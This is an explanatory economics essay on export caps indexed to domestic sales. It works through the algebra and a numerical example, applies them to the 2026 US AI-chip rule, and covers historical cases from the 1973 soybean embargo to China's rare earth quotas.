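# Export caps tied to domestic supply, from food, fuel and vaccines to AI chips

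## How an export cap tied to home sales works

In January 2026 the United States opened a legal route for selling certain advanced AI chips to China but capped those sales at half of what American customers receive. The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adapted a tool from food and fuel policy to ration computing power.

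An indexed cap limits exports to a ratio, set by the government, of sales or supply in the home market. Governments use it when a good is scarce, foreigners will pay more for it than home buyers, and they want to keep part of the supply at home without giving up exports. The cap ratio, *a*, is the number of units a seller may export for each unit sold at home. At *a* = 0.5, the American figure, a firm that sells two units at home may export one.

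An export cap tied to home sales works like a tax on exports whose proceeds subsidise home sales, though no money passes through the treasury. Sellers therefore have a reason to export less and to sell more at home, or appear to.

### Four kinds of rule

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies that keeps an inventory of export restrictions on raw materials, defines a fixed quota as "a prescribed maximum volume of permitted exports". A quota of 30 tonnes stays at 30 tonnes whether home buyers want 50 or 500. An export ban allows no exports, though officials usually grant exceptions. Under export authorisation, each shipment needs a permit that officials may refuse, so the limit depends on their decisions and nobody outside the ministry can work it out in advance. An indexed cap changes with home sales, and anyone who knows those sales can compute it.

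Most of the famous export restrictions of the past half century, on soybeans, oil, grain and vaccines, were bans or permit requirements. They are good evidence of how foreign buyers react when supplies stop, but much weaker evidence of what sellers do when each home sale lets them export more.

A domestic market obligation (DMO), which is closely related to the indexed cap, requires producers to sell a set share of their output at home, often at a capped price. If that share is *h*, producers may export up to (1 − *h*)/*h* units for each unit they sell at home. A DMO of two thirds therefore sets the same limit as a cap ratio of 0.5.

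Real rules often combine several kinds of restriction. The American chip cap is part of an authorisation system. An exporter who meets the ratio gets a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, but officials can still refuse, so if exports are far below half of home sales, the ratio may not be the reason. Most governments that limit exports fear a shortage at home. American officials cite that fear, but they also want to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking their own. The OECD's inventory excludes measures aimed at a single country and controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, so the literature on export restrictions has mostly focused on the shortage motive.

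### The algebra

The rule limits exports, *X*, to at most *a* times home sales, *D*, so *X* ≤ *aD*. In a version with tradable rights, each home sale earns the seller *a* export rights, each export uses up one right, and firms can trade rights among themselves at a price *r*.

A seller with one more unit to place has two options. Selling it abroad brings the world price minus *r*, the cost of the right. Selling it at home brings the home price plus *a* times *r*, the value of the rights that the sale earns. Competing sellers will move units from one market to the other until the two returns are equal, which gives

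*r* = (world price − home price) / (1 + *a*).

The divisor is 1 + *a* because a seller who moves a unit from the home market to the foreign one uses up one right and forfeits the *a* rights that the home sale would have earned. In either market, producers receive an average of the home and world prices per unit, with weight *a*/(1 + *a*) on the world price. Since exports equal *a* times home sales when the cap binds, exporters pay as much in total for rights as home sellers collect.

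Under a fixed export quota, whoever holds the right to export gains the gap between the world price and the home price. Economists call this gain the quota rent, and officials decide who gets it when they hand out the quota. A cap tied to home sales also creates a rent, but a firm must sell at home to get it. Firms compete for those sales, which lowers the home price and passes part of the rent to home buyers.

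Indonesia has had tradable rights of this sort. The Ministry of Trade's palm oil export regulation, *Peraturan Menteri Perdagangan Nomor 50 Tahun 2022* (2022), based export rights on home deliveries that the authorities had validated. An owner could transfer those rights to another company with the ministry's approval, but the recipient could not transfer them again. Where firms cannot trade, *r* still exists inside each company as the amount it would pay for a little more room to export. A firm that sells only abroad then cannot export at all, because half of zero home sales is zero, while a firm that sells only at home has room to export that it never uses. A ban on trading therefore makes the same ratio tighter.

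The closest worked-out theory is that of low-carbon fuel standards, which limit the average carbon content of the fuel a company sells. The company can comply by selling less petrol or more ethanol. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that the price of each fuel then equals its marginal cost plus λ(β − σ), where β is the fuel's carbon content, σ is the standard, and λ is the value to the firm of a slightly looser standard. Fuels dirtier than the standard are implicitly taxed, and cleaner fuels are implicitly subsidised. The same formula describes an export cap if each export counts as 1, each home sale counts as 0, and σ is the largest share of sales that may go abroad, *a*/(1 + *a*). The tax on an export is then λ/(1 + *a*), which is the earlier *r*, and the subsidy on a home sale is *a* times that, the earlier *a·r*, with λ equal to the gap between the two prices.

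Holland and colleagues say that their results apply to any policy that regulates a rate when its true target is a level. Export caps often do this, because a government that wants to keep a certain quantity at home, or away from a rival, regulates a ratio instead. Trade law treats algebraically similar measures differently. World Trade Organization rules allow export taxes but prohibit most other export restrictions, with exceptions, according to the OECD's database on staple crops.

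### A worked example

In a simple example, a small exporting country cannot affect the world price of 100. Its producers supply *p* units when they receive a price of *p*, and its consumers buy 150 − *p* units when they pay *p*. With free trade the home price is also 100, so producers make 100 units, consumers buy 50, and the other 50 are exported.

Now the government caps exports at half of home sales (*a* = 0.5). If the home price is *h*, producers receive an average of (50 + *h*)/1.5 per unit, and they produce that same number of units. Output must equal 1.5 times home sales, because one unit is exported for every two sold at home. So (50 + *h*)/1.5 = 1.5 × (150 − *h*), which gives a home price of about 88.5. The right to export one unit costs 7.7, and each home sale earns half a right, worth 3.8.

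The table compares the result with free trade, with a fixed quota that allows exactly the same exports, and with a ban.

| | Free trade | Indexed cap (*a* = 0.5) | Fixed quota of 30.8 | Export ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price home buyers pay | 100 | 88.5 | 90.4 | 75 |
| Price that guides production | 100 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 75 |
| Output | 100 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 75 |
| Home sales | 50 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 75 |
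| Exports | 50 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 0 |

Foreign buyers get the same amount under the cap as under the quota, but home buyers get about two units more under the cap. Under the quota, which is full, a producer who makes one more unit must sell it at home for 90.4. Under the cap, that unit sells at home for only 88.5 but also earns the producer half an export right, so producers make more.

The last of those extra units costs 92.3 to make, but the home buyer values it at only 88.5. The combined gains of consumers, producers and holders of export rights are 6,250 under free trade, about 6,158 under the quota and about 6,154 under the cap. The cap therefore leaves the country slightly worse off than the quota does for the same cut in exports. Compared with the quota, home consumers are about 116 better off under the cap, and producers are about 120 worse off if they would have held the quota rights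 themselves.

The penalty for regulating a ratio is small in this example, but it can be large. For a 10 percent cut in the carbon intensity of fuel, Holland and colleagues estimated a cost of $307 to $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A standard with a historical baseline, which limits emissions relative to past energy output, achieved the same reduction for $60 to $868. The subsidy also affects earlier stages of the supply chain. *Unintended Consequences of Transportation Carbon Policies* (Holland, Hughes and colleagues, 2013) simulated the American renewable fuel standard for 2022 and found that it would add 39 million acres of energy crops. A low-carbon fuel standard had similar effects.

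These results depend heavily on the assumption that the country is small. If foreign buyers instead depend on this exporter and will take 60 − 0.1*p* units at a price of *p*, free trade gives the same figures as before. Under the cap, however, the foreign price jumps to about 209, exports fall only to 39, and the home price drops to 72. Output rises to 117, above its free-trade level, because the average price that producers receive has gone up. Holland and colleagues prove more generally that a rate standard for fuels may raise or lower total production. An exporter with few rivals can thus impose a cap that helps both its consumers and its producers at foreign buyers' expense.

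### When capacity is fixed

In the short run producers may be unable to make more at any price. If total output is stuck at *K*, home sales are at most *K* − *X*, and the rule *X* ≤ *aD* turns into

*X* ≤ *K* × *a* / (1 + *a*).

When *a* = 0.5, exports can make up at most one third of output. People often misread this 50 percent cap as allowing half of output to be exported.

If output is fixed at 100 in the small-country example, the cap results in exports of 33.3 units, home sales of 66.7 and a home price of 83.3. A fixed quota of 33.3 gives the same quantities and home price. The ratio loses its output advantage because the subsidy cannot raise production. Output of advanced chips is often fixed for a year or more, because a new fabrication plant takes years to build. All 100 units sell under the cap only if home buyers want two thirds of them. If they will take only 50 units at any price,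 exports stop at 25 and a quarter of the capacity stands idle.

### When a cap binds

A cap binds, meaning it reduces exports, when sellers would otherwise export more than *a* units for each unit sold at home. In the small-country example, they would export one for one, so any ratio below 1 binds and a ratio of 1.2 would change nothing.

Because the limit moves with home demand, a cap can start or stop binding without any change in the law. If home demand grew from 150 − *p* to 170 − *p*, sellers would choose to export 30 units and sell 70 at home, a ratio of 0.43, so the cap would not bind. If home demand instead fell to 120 − *p*, sellers without a cap would export 80 units to make up for lost home sales. The cap would let them export only 26, fewer than before the slump, and the home price would fall to about 68. A fixed quota would still allow 30.8. The indexed cap therefore restricts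 exporters most when they most need foreign customers, even though governments tend to defend it as flexible.

Sometimes a seller stops exporting for reasons other than the cap, and the cap then has no effect. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China in the autumn of 2026 despite having American approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

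### Why sellers inflate their home sales

When a cap binds, each home sale is worth more to the seller than its price. In the small-country example the bonus is 3.8 per unit, and a firm will accept a home price up to 3.8 below its cost to get it. Holland and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the fuel case as an incentive for firms to subsidise ethanol internally. They add that market power is unlikely to change the main results, because a monopolist faces the same tax and subsidy but weighs them against marginal revenue instead of price. A dominant seller can subsidise its home sales internally through discounts, generous credit or bundled services, and outsiders would see only strong home sales.

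The government wants some of this, since the policy is meant to make goods cheaper for home buyers. Problems arise when recorded home sales don't match real use. A distributor can buy at home and leave the goods in a warehouse, or two firms can sell the same goods back and forth. The most profitable method is to record a sale at home and then secretly send the goods abroad. Each smuggled unit avoids the cost of an export right and also earns new rights, so the gain is *r* + *a·r*, the whole gap between the two prices, or 11.5 in the example. Under a fixed quota with the same legal exports, the gain from smuggling is 9.6. An indexed cap therefore gives smugglers about a fifth more to gain, and each smuggled unit also raises the legal limit by half a unit. The American regulation tries to block this by counting only chips that go to customers in the United States "for end use in the United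 States". Its success depends on whether officials can verify end use.

### Design choices

Two caps with the same ratio can have very different effects, depending on what officials count.

The cap may be based on current or cumulative home sales. A current base counts sales in the present year, for example, while the American rule counts all sales from a chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. Suppose the cap is half of home sales, and a chip sold two million units at home over three years but none this year, because customers there have moved on to newer models. A current base allows no exports, while a cumulative base allows one million, less any already exported. Cumulative counting therefore makes it easier to export ageing products, but it weakens the link between exports and present scarcity at home. A cap based only on a past year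 weakens that link further. Because past sales cannot change, the cap becomes a fixed quota and no longer subsidises home sales, which is why Holland and colleagues prefer a historical baseline for fuels.

Officials must also decide whether each product has its own cap or several share one. Indonesia let companies convert export rights earned with one palm product into rights for another, but only once. The American rule caps each chip model separately. Suppose the cap were 50 percent of domestic sales, and Americans bought 100 older chips and 900 newer ones with three times the power. Under separate caps, the seller could export 50 older chips. Under a shared cap based on total computing power, it could export 1,400, because domestic sales of the newer chips would also count toward the limit on older ones.

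The cap's unit of measurement also matters. If the cap counts items, sellers will keep their most basic goods for the home market and export their best, which earn more per export right. If it counts value, a company that sells to its own foreign subsidiary can set a low price on those exports and a high one at home to export more under the cap. The American rule counts total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. Within a single chip model, counting TPP is equivalent to counting chips, so TPP would have an advantage only if officials pooled several models.

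An export cap lowers the home price without any order from the government, but ministers facing angry shoppers may want it lower still. In the small-country example, adding a price ceiling of 80 to the cap reduces the average price producers receive to 86.7, so they cut output. Home sales fall from 61.5 to 57.8, but buyers want 70 at the ceiling price, which leaves a shortage of about 12 units. Sellers still supply the home market at the low price only because each sale there lets them export more at the higher price. Indonesia's cooking-oil programme combined a cap and a ceiling, with home deliveries under a DMO supplying oil at or below a maximum retail price.

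### Three tests: evasion, retaliation and supply

Economists use the word diversion for goods that reach a buyer an export rule was meant to exclude or limit. Signs of it include recorded home sales that exceed plausible home use, sudden exports from neighbouring countries, and a price gap that persists when lawful trade should be narrowing it. Chips can also be used by a foreign company without crossing the border, because the company can rent their computing power, which isn't possible with soybeans. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses both routes. The US government added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, and for chips going to data centres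 that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Retaliation covers what other governments do in response to a cap. A customer country may restrict something the exporter needs, impose tariffs, or subsidize its own industry to replace the missing imports. Rival exporters may react too, because when one large seller withholds supply, the world price rises, which gives them a reason to protect their own consumers with limits of their own. Fung and Korinek, in a paper for the OECD on mining, model export restrictions as a Cournot-Nash game, in which each government picks its best policy given what the others have chosen. In any real case, it is hard to tell whether a cap caused another government's response, because a government that was already planning to build its own industry may cite the cap as the reason.

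Supply effects are the changes in output, prices and investment. Output falls by about 8 percent in the small-country example, rises by 17 percent in the large-country one, and does not change when capacity is fixed, so theory alone cannot show whether a cap raises or lowers output. Effects on investment take longer and may matter more, since a company that expects a cap to last will build less capacity for export, or build it in another country. *Trade and domestic effects of export restrictions*, by Andrenelli, Kowalski and colleagues, studies cobalt, lithium and nickel by following trade flows, production patterns and the growth of domestic processing, which are sensible measures for most goods. Timing complicates all such work. Ministers usually impose these limits when a good is already scarce and its price is already rising, so a further rise proves little about the limit's effect.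 Nobody can observe the most important figure, which is how much sellers would have exported without the rule.

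## Bans on soybeans, oil and grain, 1973 to 2015

A ban is an export cap of zero, so the bans, permits and fixed quotas used from 1973 to 2015 are a benchmark for caps set as a ratio to domestic supply.

### The soybean embargo of 1973

In 1972 the Peruvian anchovy catch failed. Anchovies supplied much of the protein in animal feed, so livestock farmers around the world turned to soybeans, and a devaluation of the dollar in February 1973 made American beans cheaper abroad. By June the American farm price had reached $10 a bushel, about three times its low of the previous autumn. President Nixon was trying to hold down inflation, and on 27 June his administration stopped exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products. The full ban lasted five days, according to *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), a review for the US International Trade Commission.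 On 2 July the Commerce Department replaced the ban with export licences, which it kept until 1 October.

The department's announcement, reprinted in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Foreign Agricultural Trade of the United States* (1973), explains how the licences worked. Officials subtracted expected domestic needs from the stocks available until the end of the crop year. That left 33 million bushels for export, about half of what exporters had already contracted to deliver. Each exporter therefore got a licence for 50 percent of the undelivered balance of each soybean contract. For soybean meal, the share was 40 percent. Exporters could not transfer a licence, and it lapsed if the buyer cancelled.

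This was a fixed quota, shared out through export authorisation. Each extra bushel that officials expected Americans to need lowered the export ceiling by one bushel, whereas under an indexed cap, higher home sales raise the ceiling. Home sales, whether real or inflated, therefore did not increase a company's export allowance.

Traders who feared export controls inflated their orders. *U.S. Actions Needed To Cope With Commodity Shortages*, a 1974 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress, found that about a fifth of the reported export contracts for soybeans and meal named no final destination. Agriculture Department officials thought many of these would never ship, because traders had bought more than they needed and could cancel without penalty. The Commerce Department was using the reported contracts to judge how short supplies were, so the inflated orders made the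 shortage look worse than it was.

The licences also created a quota rent, and the way officials cut the contracts determined who received it. A trader who had bought beans in January, at an average of $4.49 a bushel, could now export only half of them but could resell the rest at home for $8.60 in July or $9.08 in August. If all 33 million bushels had been bought at the January price, the gain would have been roughly $135 million to $150 million. An interagency group had considered auctioning the licences, which would have sent the money to the Treasury, but the Commerce Department chose to cut contracts across the board. Some traders who had bought at the June peak probably lost money.

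The controls lowered prices briefly. Farmers received $6.69 a bushel in July, a third less than in June, but the price was back to $8.99 in August. The licences held back 33 million bushels, about 6 percent of the 519 million that exporters had shipped or contracted for the crop year by mid-June. The department relaxed its limits over the summer and licensed September shipments in full. GAO complained that no agency had assessed the controls afterwards, and reported that some officials opposed an assessment because it might revive criticism.

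The foreign reaction was out of proportion to the tonnage. Japan, which bought about 90 percent of its soybeans from the United States, received no warning and was allotted the same 50 percent as other buyers. German importers threatened legal action. Spain put a temporary levy on American soybeans and bought from Brazil. According to Colussi, Coppess and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences*, the European Community began paying large subsidies to its own oilseed growers, which strained farm trade with Washington into the early 1990s. Broken contracts and the lack of consultation seem to have caused much of the damage, and an indexed cap announced in advance would avoid at least some of it.

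### Brazil's soybean boom

Brazil exported 3.8 billion bushels of soybeans in 2024, more than twice as many as the United States. CNN (2019) quoted the popular explanation, that the 1973 US embargo "created the Brazilian soybean industry". The argument for this is that Japan set up an aid agency in 1974 and invested in farming in the Cerrado, the savannah of Brazil's interior. That programme lasted about 20 years, and more than 60 percent of Brazil's soybeans now come from the region.

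Brazil's soybean boom seems to have begun before the 1973 US embargo. *The rapid soybean growth in Brazil* (Cattelan and Dall'Agnol, 2018) dates the start of fast growth to the 1960s, when a government programme to boost wheat led southern farmers to plant soybeans on the same land in summer. USDA Economic Research Service's *Agriculture in Brazil and Argentina* lists much more government help, including guaranteed prices, research on tropical varieties and a farm credit system dating from 1965. Between 1970 and 1990 the government lent soybean growers nearly $28 billion at interest rates that averaged 12.5 percent below inflation. Brazilian farmers harvested fewer than 5 million acres of soybeans around 1970 and 19 million in 1977. Brazil's joint programme with Japan began only in 1980, according to *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map*, which ranks the embargo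 fifth among the causes of Brazil's rise.

Japan's own purchases also fit poorly with the popular story. Lipovsky and colleagues show that the American share of Japanese soybean imports rose from 88 percent in 1973 to 97 percent in 1982. Japan bought 185,000 tonnes of soybeans from Brazil in 1973 and none in 1982. Brazil supplied 44 percent of Japan's soybean meal imports by 1982, but that market was tiny. Japan kept buying from its cheapest supplier and paid to develop another as insurance.

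High world prices in 1973 also drew Brazilian farmers into soybeans. The embargo pushed prices outside the United States higher still for a few weeks, but the failed anchovy catch, a bad American harvest and growing demand would have raised them anyway. The embargo probably sped up the opening of the Cerrado and brought in foreign money to pay for it, but Brazil would very likely have become a major grower without the embargo. American exports of soybeans and soybean products grew from 24.7 million tonnes in 1973/74 to more than 38 million in 1982/83, while the American share of the world market fell from 80 to 61 percent.

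### The grain embargo against the Soviet Union, 1980

In January 1980 the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. American stocks were large, so the limit was not needed to protect domestic supply. The Soviet Union could still buy the 8 million tonnes a year that an earlier agreement guaranteed, but it lost about 17 million tonnes of corn and wheat that the United States had already agreed to sell. Restricting a rival is also one of the motives behind the chip cap of 2026.

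The Soviet Union turned to other suppliers. Its imports of wheat and coarse grains rose from 18.4 million tonnes in 1977/78 to 32 million in 1982/83, according to Lipovsky and colleagues, while the American share fell from 74 percent in the year before the embargo to 19 percent. Over the same five years, Canada's sales to the Soviet Union roughly quadrupled and Argentina's rose from 1.4 million to 9.6 million tonnes. The Soviet Union signed long-term contracts with both countries. When it made a new agreement with the United States in 1983, it insisted on dropping a clause that had let the United States stop sales in times of shortage.

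American farmers may have lost little at first, because grain that could not go to the Soviet Union went to markets that Canada and Argentina had left. In a statistical analysis, the Trade Commission's staff found no significant effect on American farm prices or total exports. Three of the four commissioners rejected the analysis, noting that its model left 46 percent of the variation in prices and volumes unexplained. The government spent heavily to limit farmers' losses and lost $475 million on the grain contracts it bought and resold.

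The embargo failed to keep grain from the Soviet Union because several other countries grew the same crop and were willing to sell it. A limit on AI chips can be more effective for as long as no other supplier makes chips of similar quality in large numbers. The Soviet contracts with Canada and Argentina suggest that customers will use that time to find other suppliers.

### American crude oil, 1975 to 2015

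After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which told the president to prohibit exports of crude oil and allowed exceptions in the national interest. The ban was meant to stop producers from selling domestic crude abroad while Washington held its price below the world price. Price controls ended in 1981, but the ban lasted until 2015.

Successive presidents widened the exceptions. Producers could sell crude to Canada for use there, ship a small amount of heavy Californian oil anywhere, and from 1996 export oil from Alaska's North Slope. Companies could also re-export foreign oil if they had kept it separate from American oil. Any other export needed permission from BIS, which seldom gave it. For most of this time the ban had little effect, because the United States imported a lot of crude and few producers outside Alaska had reason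 to export theirs.

The government had also limited exports of petrol and diesel, but it lifted those limits in 1981 because the end of price controls had removed the cheap domestic fuel they protected. Refineries could then buy crude that could not be exported and sell the petrol made from it at home or abroad.

Shale drilling then made the ban a practical constraint. American output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to nearly 9 million in 2014. Most of the new oil was light, while many Gulf Coast refineries had spent heavily on equipment for heavy crude. In 2011 and 2012 the main American benchmark, West Texas Intermediate, averaged more than $16 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark. Most of that gap came from a shortage of pipelines out of Oklahoma, where West Texas Intermediate is priced, though commentators often blamed the export ban. Light crude in Louisiana,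 which tankers could reach, sold close to the Brent price until late 2013. The ban itself lowered coastal prices, usually by a few dollars, only after new pipelines had carried the surplus to the coast.

Drivers got little of the discount. Severin Borenstein and Ryan Kellogg found in a 2014 article that wholesale petrol and diesel prices in the Midwest had not fallen along with the price of crude. The region still needed some fuel from the coast, and the world price of that fuel set the local price, so refiners kept the savings on crude. A ban on crude exports creates a quota rent, which goes to whoever can turn crude into something they can export. American exports of refined products more than tripled between 2005 and 2014.

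The official studies therefore concluded, to the surprise of many politicians, that lifting the ban would make petrol slightly cheaper. A 2014 report by GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, compared four modelling studies, which predicted that American crude would rise by about $2 to $8 a barrel and that fuel would fall by 1.5 to 13 cents a gallon. Fuel would fall because petrol follows the international oil price, which more American crude on the world market would lower. The oil industry had paid for some of this work. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, was more cautious in 2015 and expected fuel prices to stay the same or fall slightly. All these forecasts depended on how much shale oil drillers would produce, which nobody knew.

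Exporters meanwhile found a legal way around the ban. The regulations defined crude as oil that had not passed through a distillation tower. Many shale wells produce condensate, a very light oil that companies have to stabilise before they can ship it safely, and some did this in equipment that included a simple distillation column. In private rulings that became public in June 2014, BIS told Pioneer Natural Resources and Enterprise Products Partners that condensate treated in this way counted as a refined product, which companies could export freely. A cargo left Texas for South Korea within weeks, and in December BIS published guidance that let other firms do the same.

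Congress repealed the ban on crude oil exports in December 2015. Exports rose from under half a million barrels a day that year to almost 3 million in 2019, and a later GAO review found little sign that the repeal affected what drivers paid for fuel. The effect of the repeal is hard to isolate because world oil prices had collapsed in late 2014 and the gap between American and foreign crude prices had already narrowed.

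Where a chip cap leaves foreigners free to rent computing power, the owners of data centres are in the refiners' position.

### Rice and wheat, 2007 to 2011

In October 2007 India restricted exports of ordinary rice, and it banned them the following April. Vietnam stopped signing new export contracts early in 2008, and Egypt and Cambodia also limited sales. The price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months, to around $1,000 a tonne, in a year when the world harvest was good. Importers, above all the Philippines, pushed prices up further by rushing to buy. Prices began to fall in May, when Japan signalled that it might re-export rice from its stocks.

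Wheat exporters also restricted exports. Russia taxed them, Ukraine set fixed quotas, Kazakhstan imposed a ban and Argentina withheld permits. Each government was protecting its consumers from a price rise that the other governments' restrictions were helping to cause.

Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, tried to measure how much of the price rise governments had caused. They used the ratio of each country's domestic price to the world price, which they call *T*, rather than counting bans or quotas. Export restrictions and import tariff cuts both lower *T* because they hold the domestic price down. If output is fixed in the short run and buyers everywhere are equally responsive to price, a fall in the consumption-weighted average of *T* raises the world price by about the same percentage.

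The two results follow from a short calculation. World rice prices rose by 127 percent between 2005 and 2008, to 2.27 times their 2005 level. Average *T* for rice fell by 46 percent, which on its own would have multiplied the price by 1.46. Everything else, such as bad weather and low stocks, must then have multiplied it by about 1.55, because 1.46 × 1.55 is roughly 2.27. The policy share is 46 / (46 + 55), or about 45 percent.

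| | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Average *T* in 2005 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Average *T* in 2008 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Rise in world price, 2005 to 2008 | 127% | 114% |
| Rise that policy alone would have caused | 46% | 28% |
| Rise that everything else alone would have caused | 55% | 67% |
| Share due to policy | 45% | 29% |

The 45 percent includes the effect of importers' policies, though people often quote it as the effect of export bans. An importer that cuts its tariff to shield its consumers pushes up the world price just as an exporter does. Martin and Anderson compare the result to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better and anyone who stays seated sees worse. If every country cut *T* by the same proportion, the world price would rise just enough to leave all domestic prices unchanged. In practice, Asian governments held down domestic wheat prices more than African or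 Latin American governments did, which left other countries with more of the rise.

The method can overstate or understate the effect of policy. A domestic price can lag behind the world price for reasons unrelated to trade policy, such as long contracts or high transport costs, and the method counts any such lag as policy. The figures for developing countries after 2004 are also less reliable than the earlier ones, as Martin and Anderson acknowledge. The rule that a fall in *T* raises the price by the same percentage is accurate only for small changes. If every country had cut *T* by 46 percent, the world price would have had to rise by 85 percent to cancel it out, since 1/0.54 is about 1.85. For changes as large as those in rice, the 45 percent may therefore be too low. That estimate is stronger evidence that policy mattered a great deal than of the exact size of the effect.

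### How one restriction prompts another

Martin and Anderson take each government's policy as given. In *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy* (2016), Giordani, Rocha and Ruta ask whether one government's restriction leads others to follow. Their model assumes that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. When the price of food rises above the level people are used to, a government in the model that cares about their welfare taxes exports just enough to bring the domestic price back to that level.

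The simplest example has two identical exporters and one group of importers that takes no action. Exporters' supply and importers' demand are equally sensitive to price, and under free trade the world price would be 10 above what consumers in the exporting countries will accept. If only one exporter acts, it needs a tax of about 13 to bring its domestic price down to the acceptable level, because the tax also raises the world price a little. That rise hurts consumers in the other exporting country, whose government then imposes its own tax, which raises the world price again. The taxes stop rising when both reach 20. The world price is then 20 above the acceptable level instead of 10, and consumers in each exporting country pay the same as they would have if only their own government had acted.

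To test this, they collected monthly data on 77 countries and 33 food products from 2008 to 2011 and found 281 export restrictions or cuts in import protection. A country was more likely to have such a measure in place when other countries' measures covered more of the world trade in that product. Coverage reached 74 percent of trade in wheat and 36 percent in rice, but was close to zero for bananas.

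Prices and policies affect each other, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Giordani and colleagues used rainfall to identify price changes unrelated to policy, and elections and disputes over food safety rules to identify policy changes unrelated to price. They estimate that each extra percentage point of trade covered by these measures went with a 1.1 to 2.8 percent rise in the world price of staples. Measures covered 16 percent of trade in the average staple, so a simple extrapolation gives a price rise of 18 to 45 percent. That is roughly in line with Martin and Anderson's estimate for rice, although the years and methods differ.

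The data record whether a measure existed but not how strict it was, so a 5 percent export tax counts the same as a total ban, and they don't cover subsidies. Much of the data also comes from monitoring that began after the 2008 financial crisis, so it is a better guide to the restrictions of 2010 and 2011 than to the rice panic of early 2008, the case people most often have in mind. The chain reaction also requires several exporters, each with frightened consumers. That describes grain well but applies much less to a good with one dominant exporter, whose customers are more likely to respond by building their own supply.

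On 5 August 2010, after a severe drought, Russia announced that it would stop grain exports from the middle of the month. Chicago wheat futures rose that day by the maximum the exchange allowed, but the ban's effect on prices is hard to measure because they had been climbing steeply since June, when traders already knew about the drought. Egypt, the world's largest wheat importer, had to replace cargoes it had already bought. Ukraine followed with fixed quotas in October. Inside Russia, grain piled up in the exporting south while the drought-stricken Volga region ran short, and the government had to subsidise rail transport between them.

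The ban ended on 1 July 2011. Russia exported more wheat the next season than it had before the drought, and later in the decade it became the world's largest wheat exporter. This single ban, which lasted less than a year and followed an obvious disaster, seems to have done little lasting harm to Russian farming.

### Argentina's wheat and beef permits

Argentina kept its limits for much longer. In March 2006 President Néstor Kirchner's government suspended most beef exports to lower shop prices, then allowed a fraction of earlier volumes, and later required a permit for each shipment. It limited wheat exports from 2007. Officials estimated the harvest, subtracted what Argentine millers would need, and released permits for some of the remainder, often late and in instalments. The American licences of 1973 were also based on subtracting domestic needs from supply. Argentine officials also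 made meat packers keep stock for the home market before they could export, which brought the beef rules closer to a DMO.

The permits affected wheat mainly by creating uncertainty. Exporters who did not know when the next permits would come had no reason to pay farmers the full export price, and millers, facing fewer rival buyers, could offer less. Farmers switched to other crops, including barley and soybeans. Soybean exports were heavily taxed but did not face the same quantity limits. The area under wheat fell from about 6 million hectares in 2007 to little more than 3 million in 2012, the smallest in about a century. Although the government had intended to make bread cheap, by the middle of 2013 wheat was so scarce that flour mills were paying more than the world price.

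Drought hurt the harvest in some of those years, so the permits were not solely to blame. The increase in planting after they ended is stronger evidence of their effect. A new president, Mauricio Macri, abolished the permits and the export tax on wheat in December 2015, and farmers increased the wheat area from about 4.4 million hectares to more than 6 million in a single season. Because he also devalued the peso that month, it is impossible to say how much each change contributed.

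Argentina's limits on beef exports seemed to work for years before they failed. Ranchers who expect low prices send breeding cows to slaughter, which increases the supply of meat and lowers prices further but leaves fewer cows to produce calves. Argentines ate nearly 70 kilograms of beef each in 2009, about as much as people anywhere in the world. But the national herd shrank from nearly 59 million animals in 2007 to about 48 million in 2011, and once ranchers began holding back cows to rebuild it, the retail price of beef roughly doubled in about a year. Exports had fallen by around three quarters from their 2005 level. The drought of 2008 and 2009 also killed cattle, but Uruguay, which had the same drought and did not restrict exports, kept its herd fairly steady and for a time exported more beef than Argentina, its far larger neighbour.

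## China's rare earth quotas and the trade law on export limits

When China tightened its export limits on rare earths in 2010, it supplied about 97 percent of the world market, whereas Argentina had limited goods that many other countries also sold. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lamps, catalysts and glass polishing. China set a fixed export quota in tonnes and also capped mining and processing. Together these limits reserved most of the output for Chinese buyers, much as an indexed cap does, and they led to a detailed legal ruling on whether a government may reserve output in this way.

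### The quotas and the cut of 2010

China limited rare earth exports from at least 2002, and it added caps on mining in 2006 and on processing in 2007. The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *China* (2014), the report of the panel that later ruled on the system, describes how it worked in 2012. That year, miners could extract ore containing 93,800 tonnes of rare earth oxide, and processors could produce 90,400 tonnes, since processing loses about 4 percent. Exporters could ship 30,996 tonnes by gross weight, which China equated with 24,000 tonnes of oxide. Legal exports could therefore be at most 27 percent of legal output, or a cap ratio of 0.36.

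Companies earned no export rights by selling rare earths at home. Officials gave each company a share of the quota equal to the average of its shares of China's export tonnage and export value over the previous three years. A company with 10 percent of the tonnage and 20 percent of the value got 15 percent of the quota. Companies could not trade their allowances and had to return any unused part by 31 October. The metal could then go to Chinese buyers.

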